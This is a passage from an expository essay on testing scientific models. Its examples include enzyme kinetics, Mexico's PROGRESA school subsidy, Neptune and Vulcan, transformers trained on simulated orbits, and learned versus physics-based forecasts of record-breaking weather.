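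Suppose a researcher is studying how fast a liver enzyme removes a drug from the blood. With constant clearance, doubling the level of the drug doubles the amount removed. But enzymes can become saturated, so that above some level they hardly work any faster. If $x$ is the level in the blood, her two models of the amount removed per hour are

$$\text{linear: } 2x \qquad\qquad \text{saturating: } \frac{20x}{10+x}$$

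In the saturating model, the enzyme never removes more than 20 units an hour. This limit matters because a patient's drug level is steady only when the body removes the drug as fast as it absorbs it. For a patient who absorbs 16 units an hour, the linear model predicts a steady level of 8, and the saturating model predicts 40. For a patient who absorbs more than 20 units an hour, the saturating model predicts that the drug will build up without limit.

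The researcher now takes a reading at level 40 and finds that the enzyme removes 16.3 units an hour. If she keeps only a lookup table, she fills in the row for 40, but the rows for 39 and 41 remain empty. If she has the two models, she can reject the linear one, which predicted 80, and change her prediction for every other level. At level 25, where she has never taken a reading, her prediction drops from 50 to about 14.

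### Where to test

Suppose the errors in her readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5. The *likelihood* of a reading under a model is how probable the reading would be if the model were true, and for a bell curve this is proportional to $e^{-(\text{reading} - \text{prediction})^2 / 2\sigma^2}$. Dividing the likelihood under the first model by the likelihood under the second gives the factor by which she should multiply her odds of the first model against the second.

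If one of the models is true, each reading equals its prediction plus an error $e$. Let $d$ be the true model's prediction minus the other's. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{(d+e)^2 - e^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{d^2 + 2de}{2\sigma^2}$$

The errors average zero, so each reading adds $d^2/2\sigma^2$ on average. To get from even odds to odds of 20 to 1, she needs a total of $\ln 20$, or about 3.

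| Level | Linear prediction | Saturating prediction | Readings needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.198 | about 382,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.82 | about 45 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.62 | 1 |
| 40 | 80 | 16 | 1 |

So the level she tests at matters far more than the number of readings. One reading at level 3 gives more evidence than 45 at level 1, and at very low levels she could take readings for years without learning which model is right. These figures are averages, so with 45 readings at level 1 she has only an even chance of reaching 20 to 1. She would need about 160 for a 95 per cent chance.

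The calculation assumes that one of the two models is true and that the errors follow the bell curve exactly. At level 40, it gives average odds with more than 3,500 digits, which are not credible because the chance of a mislabelled sample is far greater than such odds allow. Both models could also be wrong. If the reading at level 40 were 50, the formula would give overwhelming odds in favour of the linear model, even though its prediction would be off by 60 standard deviations, only because the saturating model's prediction would be off by 68.

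The most informative condition may be dangerous to test. No ethics committee would let the researcher raise a patient's level to 40. She could test liver cells in a dish instead, but then she has to assume that the enzyme works the same way there as in the body. She also has no reason to look at high levels until she has the saturating model in mind. Bar-Yam recommends that researchers design their observations to sample the possible conditions as well as they can, and values controlled experiments partly because they allow this. Researchers should choose the conditions before seeing the responses. Someone who judges weather forecasters only on days when a storm came, for example, will reward those who always predict storms.

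### Fit, held-out data and changed conditions

The weakest evidence for a model is that it fits the data its author used to build it. Suppose the researcher takes eleven readings, at levels 1 to 11, hides the one at level 10, and fits a curve with ten adjustable numbers to the others. The curve passes exactly through all ten readings, so it fits their errors too, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*. If the linear model is true, the correct value at level 10 is 20, but the curve's prediction there has a typical error of about 21. A straight line fitted to the same ten readings misses most of them slightly, but its typical error at level 10 is 0.3.

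Researchers can overfit without using such an extreme curve. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, point out that economists commonly revise a model until it fits and then report the fit as evidence for it. They did some of this themselves, choosing the exact form of their model of family decisions partly by its fit.

A held-out test detects overfitting because the curve cannot follow the errors in readings the researcher hid. But like Breiman's tests, it only provides evidence about further cases from the same source, so it does not distinguish between models that agree on all those cases. If every reading comes from patients with levels below 1, the hidden readings do too, and the linear and saturating models will both predict them well. The flat line for the heated house would pass any held-out test that used only data from days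 when the thermostat was working.

To tell such models apart, researchers have to test them under changed conditions, for instance by turning off the furnace. Todd and Wolpin describe an example from 1982, when a company offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted several models to data from before the offer and used them to forecast how many workers would leave. A model in which workers plan ahead forecast the effect better than a purely statistical one. Success in such a test is evidence that a model's relationships are invariant under that particular change, but weaker evidence that they are invariant under others, such as a cut in pensions.

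### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that a theory came before the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the older definitions: a *prediction* is a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when its author constructed the theory, and an *accommodation* is a consequence that somebody had already verified. *Predictivism* is the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do.

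John Maynard Keynes thought it made no difference whether a model was proposed before or after the observation used to test it. The likelihood formula supports his view, since it contains no term for the date of the proposal. If one researcher proposes the saturating model before the reading at level 40 and another proposes the same model afterwards, both models give the same predictions for every patient, so it would be odd for a doctor to trust one and not the other.

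The philosopher John Worrall argues that how strongly evidence supports a theory depends on whether the theorist used it to build the theory, not on when it became known. Suppose the researcher believes the enzyme saturates but doesn't know the maximum rate, and chooses 20 because it matches the reading at level 40. That reading then supports a maximum rate of 20 if the enzyme saturates. It gives little support to saturation itself, because she could have matched almost any other reading by choosing a different maximum.

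*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a fault only when the theorist's methods don't guard against overfitting. A theorist who penalises extra adjustable parameters, or tests each version on held-out data, can use all the evidence without harm. On this view, a successful prediction is valuable partly because it is a sign that the theorist did not overfit.

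This position seems the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust a model. If outsiders can inspect every step of how the model was built, it matters little whether the prediction came before or after the observations. Usually they cannot, and they have no way to tell how many versions the researcher discarded. Someone who tests 20 unrelated factors, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking important by accident, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. A forecast published beforehand rules out this kind of search. Readers can discount McFadden's famous BART figure because Train also published the original forecast.

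Holding data back for testing makes a model less precise, because it is fitted to fewer observations. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, accept that an ideal analyst, who settled on all the candidate models in advance, would do better to use all the data. They then imagine a policy maker who hires two modellers and rewards them for good fit. If the modellers see all the data, they have an incentive to adjust their models to it and overstate how well they fit. In a numerical example, the policy maker did best by giving them only half of an experiment's data, from either the treated or the untreated participants, and asking them to predict features of the other half.

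### A school subsidy in Mexico

Todd and Wolpin's own study is a test of this kind. In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. For the evaluation, the government chose 506 villages and randomly assigned 320 to receive the payments and 186 to serve as controls. Payments began in autumn 1998. They rose with the child's grade, from 70 pesos a month in the third grade to 255 for a girl and 225 for a boy in the ninth. With some smaller benefits, they came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

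Todd and Wolpin wanted to predict the effect of the payments without using any data on families who had received them. School was already free, so they had no records of how attendance changed with its price. But a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages varied. In the simplest version of their model, a family sends a child to school if

$$v > w - b$$

where $v$ is what schooling is worth to the family, $w$ is the wage the child could earn, and $b$ is the subsidy. A subsidy of 1,000 pesos therefore has the same effect as a wage that is 1,000 pesos lower. If Todd and Wolpin could learn from unsubsidised families how attendance varies with wages, they could calculate the effect of a subsidy that nobody had yet received.

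This assumes, among other things, that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, and that wages vary for reasons unrelated to how much parents value schooling. For that variation, Todd and Wolpin relied partly on distance from the nearest city, which in their model affects what a child can earn but does not directly affect how parents value school. That last assumption is debatable, since parents near a city may expect schooling to lead to better jobs.

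In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another baby and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to landless families in the control villages and to families in the other villages before the payments began. They then added the subsidy to each family's budget and calculated what the families would do.

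The working paper gives these results for children aged 12 to 15, the group in which attendance had room to rise:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted (%) | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Attendance with the subsidy, actual (%) | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| Effect of the subsidy, predicted (percentage points) | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Effect of the subsidy, measured (percentage points) | 7.9 to 11.5 | 3.1 to 6.8 |

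The measured effects are ranges because the researchers compared villages with each other, compared the subsidised villages before and after the subsidy, and combined the two comparisons. The predicted effects are ranges because the researchers compared the attendance the model predicted with the subsidy to the actual attendance of three groups without it.

The attendance figures make the model look better than it was. In the control villages in the same year, it underestimated attendance by 4.7 percentage points for girls and 3.7 for boys. Its large predicted effect of the subsidy offset these underestimates, but that effect was about right for girls and too large for boys. The measured effect for boys is uncertain because, with 262 boys in the subsidised villages and 182 in the controls, chance alone could easily shift a simple comparison by four points. When Todd and Wolpin included families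 with land, the measured effects were larger for boys and similar to those for girls.

The model did worse on some smaller groups. Among children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, it overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These groups contained only 66 girls and 96 boys, so chance may again explain part of the error.

Researchers including Todd had reported the programme's effects by 2000, so the model's results were not predictions under the older definition. They still met Worrall's standard because the model's numbers did not come from subsidised families. However, readers have to trust that knowing the effects did not influence any of the modelling choices. The economists published the final version in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

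*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) reviews later studies that combine models with experiments, and the results are mixed. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan fitted a model to teachers in an Indian scheme that paid them according to their attendance, and accurately predicted the attendance of teachers outside the scheme. Lise, Seitz and Smith fitted a model of job search to Canadian welfare recipients who had not been offered an earnings supplement. It predicted well how many recipients of the supplement would find work in British Columbia, but predicted too many in New Brunswick.

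A standard model of household spending failed more clearly in PROGRESA itself. Angelucci and Attanasio found that the model predicted urban families would spend a smaller share of their budget on food once they received the payments, but the share rose. They suspected this was because the programme paid women, whereas the model treats a household as a single decision-maker. In households headed by single women, the model's estimates stayed the same after the payments began, which is consistent with their explanation.

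### Neptune and Vulcan

Todd and Wolpin say that when a model fails to predict the outcome of a randomised experiment, the researcher knows that the model is wrong. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so hidden differences between them are unlikely to explain the failure. But a model contains many assumptions, and the researcher cannot tell from the failure which of them is wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in general, and the history of astronomy has two famous examples.

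In the early nineteenth century, Uranus drifted from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Their calculation combined Newton's law of gravity with a list of the known planets and estimates of their masses. Any of these could have been wrong. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law but assumed the list was missing a planet, and he calculated where that planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

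Mercury also departed from its calculated path. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was moving slightly too fast, by what astronomers now put at 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same solution and proposed that one or more unseen bodies were orbiting closer to the Sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. This time the error was in Newton's law of gravity. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds without an unknown planet.

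Le Verrier's reasoning was equally good both times, and he could not have known from the failed predictions alone which assumption to change. A separate test of the new assumption settled the matter for Uranus, since a planet large enough to disturb its orbit should be visible through a telescope. Repeated failures to find Vulcan made its existence less likely, but astronomers could always suppose that it was too small to see or hidden by the Sun's glare.

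Others did try changing the law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that Mercury's motion would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the exponent to match Mercury, so the match was not evidence for the new law. The same exponent would also shift the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century, and in 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out. Einstein's theory had no such number to adjust, so by Worrall's standard Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for it, even though astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century.

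### What a passed test leaves open

When a model passes a test, other models might pass it too. In the Indian study, two versions of the model predicted the other teachers' attendance about equally well. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a different model of PROGRESA, in which each child's schooling is decided separately and the subsidy can affect families differently from other income. Its predictions for several changes to the programme were surprisingly similar to the other model's. This agreement is a good reason to rely on those predictions, but it doesn't help us decide which model describes how families make decisions.

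Bar-Yam accepts that even a tested model remains uncertain for conditions that nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin, for example, used their model to design a different subsidy. Nearly all children attended the early grades anyway, so their new design removed the payments for grades three to five and raised the later ones by 43 per cent, which kept the cost per family about the same. The model predicted that this would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter. The experiment tested only one payment schedule, so it could not confirm this directly. The prediction depends on older children responding to larger payments as the model predicts.

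The test's success also doesn't show what would happen if the programme kept so many children out of work that employers had to raise wages for the rest, making school less attractive. Todd and Wolpin calculated that a 25 per cent rise in children's wages would reduce the programme's effect on years of schooling by 15 per cent for girls and 31 per cent for boys, but they had no data on how far wages would rise. To find out, the government could have subsidised every village in some districts and none in others, then compared children's wages in the two groups.

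## Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Unlike economists who study families' decisions, physicists know the mechanism behind planetary orbits. Researchers can therefore simulate millions of orbits, train a neural network to predict them, and check whether the network has learned anything like the law of gravity.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that its speed varies along the ellipse in a regular way. An astronomer who has recorded part of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it and predict the planet's later positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun,

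$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Kepler's laws follow from this force and Newton's laws of motion, but Newton's laws also cover other cases. Suppose a collision gives a planet a sudden push. An ellipse fitted to the old orbit is now useless, whereas Newton's laws give the new orbit from the planet's position and new velocity.

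Both methods predict the same positions as long as nothing disturbs the planets. We therefore cannot tell from a record of undisturbed orbits which method a predictor uses, just as we could not tell from the fuel records which house had a working furnace and which had an electric heater.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one to ten planets, and the data listed their positions at intervals of either a week or six months. The network learned to predict each position from the ones before it. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. A program that only continued each ellipse at the right speed could have made perfect predictions.

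On solar systems that it had not seen, the network's predictions had an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. This is partly because planets move little between observations. Guessing that a planet stays where it is gives a mean squared error about 650 times smaller than guessing its average position. The network's error was 6,000 times smaller than that of the stationary guess, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead using its own predictions as inputs.

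### The inductive bias probe

The network's accuracy could not show what it had learned, so Vafa and colleagues studied how it learned new tasks. Training a network further on a few examples of a new task is called *fine-tuning*. How the network then responds to other inputs depends on its inductive bias, so a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise using the quantities that matter in that theory.

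The state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues also studied simpler systems, including the lattice. In the lattice, a marker starts at the first of five positions in a row, and each move takes it left, takes it right or leaves it in place. The state is the marker's current position. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the marker at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

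The *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next item in many sequences, such as the marker's next move.
2. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences labelled in this way.
3. Record which labels the fine-tuned network gives to other sequences.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
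5. Check how often two sequences get the same label if they lead to the same state, and how often they get different labels if they lead to different states.

If the network had learned to track the marker's position, then after seeing that "right, right, left" has the label 1, it should also give 1 to "right, stay", which ends at the same position. Vafa and colleagues only check whether the network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state. They don't grade the labels as right or wrong for states missing from the examples, since either label would be consistent with the rules.

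They also used the board game Othello, in which the state is the arrangement of tiles on the board. These are the results for the transformer, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative model:

| | Lattice, trained on sequences | Lattice, untrained | Othello, trained on games | Othello, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state, same label | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
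| Different states, different labels | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The untrained networks skipped the first step. The trained networks' top prediction was a legal move every time in the lattice and 99.9 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet by these scores, training on 20 million games had not made the transformer any more likely to use the Othello board when learning something new. Other types of network did better on the lattice, and the best scored 0.78 and 0.92.

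Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation. Different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and telling them apart does little to help a network that only has to predict moves. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards that allowed different moves, but only 0.46 for boards that allowed the same ones.

But the probe clearly missed something useful that the transformer had learned about the board from training on games. The transformer's probe scores were no better than those of an untrained one. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both in a separate test to predict which player had more tiles on the board, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, and the untrained one 75.4 per cent.

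For orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with weighted sums of the numbers in the state. They compared the fine-tuned network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. The network often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar ones.

### Predicting forces

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on gravity directly by fine-tuning it on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$,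 in which the force does not depend on distance.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. It seems safer to conclude that no short formula describes the network's predictions, and that the search returned whatever formula happened to fit each sample best.

A planet's path around a much heavier star does not reveal the planet's mass, which could make the task unfair. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both moved noticeably. This time the formula was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong, although the force does decrease with distance.

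For comparison, the researchers used an oracle that found the two most similar known states and predicted the force from those. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's formula from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The oracle is a version of the method of analogues, and it worked because the researchers had chosen which variables it compared.

In a smaller test, they gave three language models from 2025 ten of the 450 force values for each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other values were poor. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

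### Why the network fitted ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to three choices in the network's design. The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. Each symbol is represented by numbers that are random when training begins, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

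The network learned this only partly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from a weighted sum of the numbers that represented it in the trained network, and the $R^2$ was 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the recovered positions, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. The network predicted positions so well that it may have stored them in some more complicated form, but a network without a good map of space will have trouble working out distances and therefore forces.

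In a simpler problem, with a point moving back and forth along a line, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training observations $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Halving the number of bins reduced the shortfall from a perfect map by a factor of about 2.5, while doubling the data reduced it by a factor of about 2.2. But using fewer bins makes each one wider, so the predictions are less precise.

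The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the second problem, which is that errors build up. To make a long forecast, the network uses each prediction as its next input, so a small error gives it a history slightly unlike those in its training data, which leads to a larger error. In their simulations, planets often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from small errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

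The network still did not learn forces. The remaining problem was the length of its *context*, which is the number of past positions it can use for a prediction. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts, then tried to recover two sets of quantities from the numbers inside each network: the force on the planet, and the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse. These are the approximate $R^2$ values:

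| Positions in the context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short context favours forces because of how Newton's law determines motion. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, and the steps are short, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx \mathbf{r}_t + (\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1}) + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

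where $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and they need only the last two positions. The acceleration is the only other thing the network has to work out. Geometry alone wouldn't be enough, because it takes at least three points to fix an ellipse around a known focus. A network with 100 positions has more than enough points to fit the ellipse and continue it.

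The networks with long contexts also made better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. So anyone who chose between these networks by testing them on held-out data, as Breiman recommended, would have picked one that fitted ellipses.

A short context alone would probably not have fixed the original network, because it rounds positions into coarse bins. Each bin is about 0.014 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Over one week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth's next position by about one bin. For Jupiter the shift is only about 4 per cent of a bin, so two or three rounded positions would contain almost no information about the force, and the network would need a much longer stretch of the orbit to detect it.

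Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every planet the same star, so that the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues had used stars of different masses. A network would need at least three positions to infer the mass of an unfamiliar star, because two show the planet's velocity but not its acceleration.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

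Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the probe alters the network it is meant to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment and fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had, its predicted forces had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true ones on 50 sets of unfamiliar systems. When they left the network unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of its internal values to the forces, the correlation was 0.91. The same method applied to the raw coordinates gave 0.45, so the network must have contributed to the higher correlation.

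They found that fine-tuning had made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to recover from the network. They blame the fine-tuning data because, they say, every star in it had the same mass. That is true of the solar-system test, but Vafa and colleagues report using stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses in the larger test.

Internò and colleagues also say that they recovered Newton's law, which is an overstatement. Their best formula contains a $1/r^2$ term, but also a sine term that they call residual noise. The method did badly on Venus, where the correlation fell to about 0.4, and on Uranus, where the strength of the force was wrong by about 70 per cent.

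Recovering the force from a network does not show that the network uses forces to make its predictions. Any network that predicts the next position accurately has to contain something close to the acceleration, because the acceleration can be approximated from the next position and the last two. Liu and colleagues recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95) even from their long-context network, which they classed as fitting ellipses. The 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a network that uses forces or one that fits ellipses.

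The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Information about the force was probably present in the network, but the network did not use it well when it learned a new task from a few examples. The second finding matters more to anyone who wants to fine-tune such a network on a new problem. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, overstates the result when it cites the orbit study as showing that models consistently fail to internalise Newtonian mechanics.

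*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) also reports poor force predictions after fine-tuning. The researchers trained a similar transformer on 100,000 systems with one planet each, again with 7,000 bins, and then fine-tuned it on 25 true forces per orbit. They scored the direction of its predicted forces on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is unrelated to the truth. The average was 0.34, although gravity always points towards the star and the star's position was in the data. Using positions relative to the star, and training the network to track how its representation of each planet changes over time, raised the score to 0.54. Both scores come from a single training run.

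Christou and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts do not always follow the laws of physics more closely. When they modified one network to compare the positions and movements of the bodies, its average forecast error fell by about two-thirds. But angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant in a real orbit, varied more in the new forecasts.

### What the researchers already knew

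Liu and colleagues added three modest assumptions: nearby points are similar, small errors should not ruin a forecast, and the recent past matters most. Each holds for many physical systems, and none involves gravity. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that such assumptions require little knowledge of the law, but that without them "it is impossible to learn". Experiments on a few designs cannot establish impossibility.

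The choice of two positions relied on more knowledge than the abstract suggests. Liu and colleagues chose that number because they knew that in Newton's mechanics a planet's position and velocity determine its future path. They also knew to look for forces inside the network, and they acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for. An astronomer in 1650 with the same network and data would not have had this reason to prefer two positions, and would probably have chosen 100 because the forecasts were more accurate.

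Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would predict better in situations unlike its training data. A good test would be to give a simulated planet a sudden push. For many steps afterwards, a network with a context of 100 positions would be fitting one ellipse to parts of two different orbits. A network that computes forces from two positions should be accurate again after a single step, because the push changes the planet's velocity but not the force at any given place.

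## Record-breaking weather: physics-based and learned forecasts

For real weather, unlike the simulated planets, physics-based models and neural networks have both produced forecasts for the same days. Researchers can compare the two on days that broke local records, when the weather was more extreme than anything in the training data for that place and time of year.

### Two ways of stepping the weather forward

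A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. Equations for motion, heat and moisture give the change in each number over a few minutes. The model then applies the same equations to the new state, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. For example, wind that carries heat from one box to the next changes the temperature by roughly

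$$\Delta T = \frac{u\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\,(T_{\text{upwind}} - T)$$

where $u$ is the wind speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\Delta x$ the distance between boxes. In ten minutes, a wind of 10 metres per second moves air 6 kilometres. If the boxes are 9 kilometres apart and the upwind box is 0.3 degrees warmer, the temperature rises by 0.2 degrees. The formula works the same way at 45 degrees as at 15, so nothing special happens when the temperature passes a historical record. Physics-based models are weaker on processes smaller than a box, such as individual clouds, for which they use approximate rules that modellers have adjusted to past weather.

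The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 kilometres wide, stacked in 137 layers.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. NVIDIA's FourCastNet calculates

$$x(t + 6\text{ hours}) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

where $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere, described by 20 variables at about a million points, $M$ is the network and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training changes $\theta$ until the output is close, on average, to the state that followed. A five-day forecast takes 20 such steps. According to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, a trained network of this kind runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based models.

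Learned weather models usually train on ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining measurements with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them. Most learned models also need a physics-based system to estimate the state from which each forecast starts, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The success of learned models therefore does not show that a model could forecast the weather equally well from instrument readings alone, although the first models that try to do so are now appearing.

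### Records set after 2017

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against learned forecasts in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three networks, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University, with HRES. For each land point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for thousands because it covers many points and lasts for days.

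When all days were counted, the networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), and its advantage was largest at the shortest lead times. The networks forecast too few records, and the temperatures they forecast were usually too low for heat records and too high for cold records. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas physical principles let HRES extrapolate.

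A lack of training examples can't be the whole explanation, at least for one version of GraphCast that they also tested. Its developers had fine-tuned it on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the 2020 records, yet it underestimated those records in the same way.

### Cyclones removed from the training data

Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment by choosing what the training data contained. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet from scratch, five on each of five data sets. The first data set was complete. The second excluded every state with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this roughly meant removing every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. The third was the same size as the second but kept all the strong cyclones, to check that the amount of data did not matter. Of the last two, one lacked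 strong cyclones only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic.

They then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The networks whose training data included strong cyclones predicted the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed to predict it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in one day, all their forecasts began with the storm weakening, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. An emergency planner using these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. These networks were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so a normal held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

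The networks trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better there. They predicted intensification for all the test storms, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as the networks trained on complete data. Training on strong cyclones in one ocean evidently helped them forecast strong cyclones in another.

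The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these low pressures alone did not help. Those storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The two kinds of storm have different winds at the same pressure.

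The way Sun and colleagues removed the cyclones may have exaggerated the failure. Because training also uses the next two states, they had to delete the states 6 and 12 hours before the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals. A storm at 990 therefore remained in the data only if it did not fall below 988 in the next 12 hours. A network trained on such data is likely to predict that storms stop intensifying at about that point. Real weather records have a milder form of the same fault, because the strongest storm on record never intensified further, but they do not leave out a quarter of all the data.

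The networks also did not need consistent physics to forecast well. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward effects of rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, neither the networks trained on complete data nor those trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance. Sun and colleagues infer that the missing storms caused the second group's poor forecasts, and that enforcing the balance might not fix them.

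### Scoring only the days that broke records

Much of the reply to Zhang and colleagues concerns how they chose which forecasts to score. Suppose a weather pattern leads to a temperature of 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 degrees, each equally likely, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. The best forecast of the average is 40, and the local record is 41. The table shows the average error from always forecasting 40 and from always forecasting 43.

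| Days scored | Average outcome | Error of forecasting 40 | Error of forecasting 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 40 | 0 | 3 too high |
| Days above 41 | 43 | 3 too low | 0 |
| Days above 43 | 44 | 4 too low | 1 too low |

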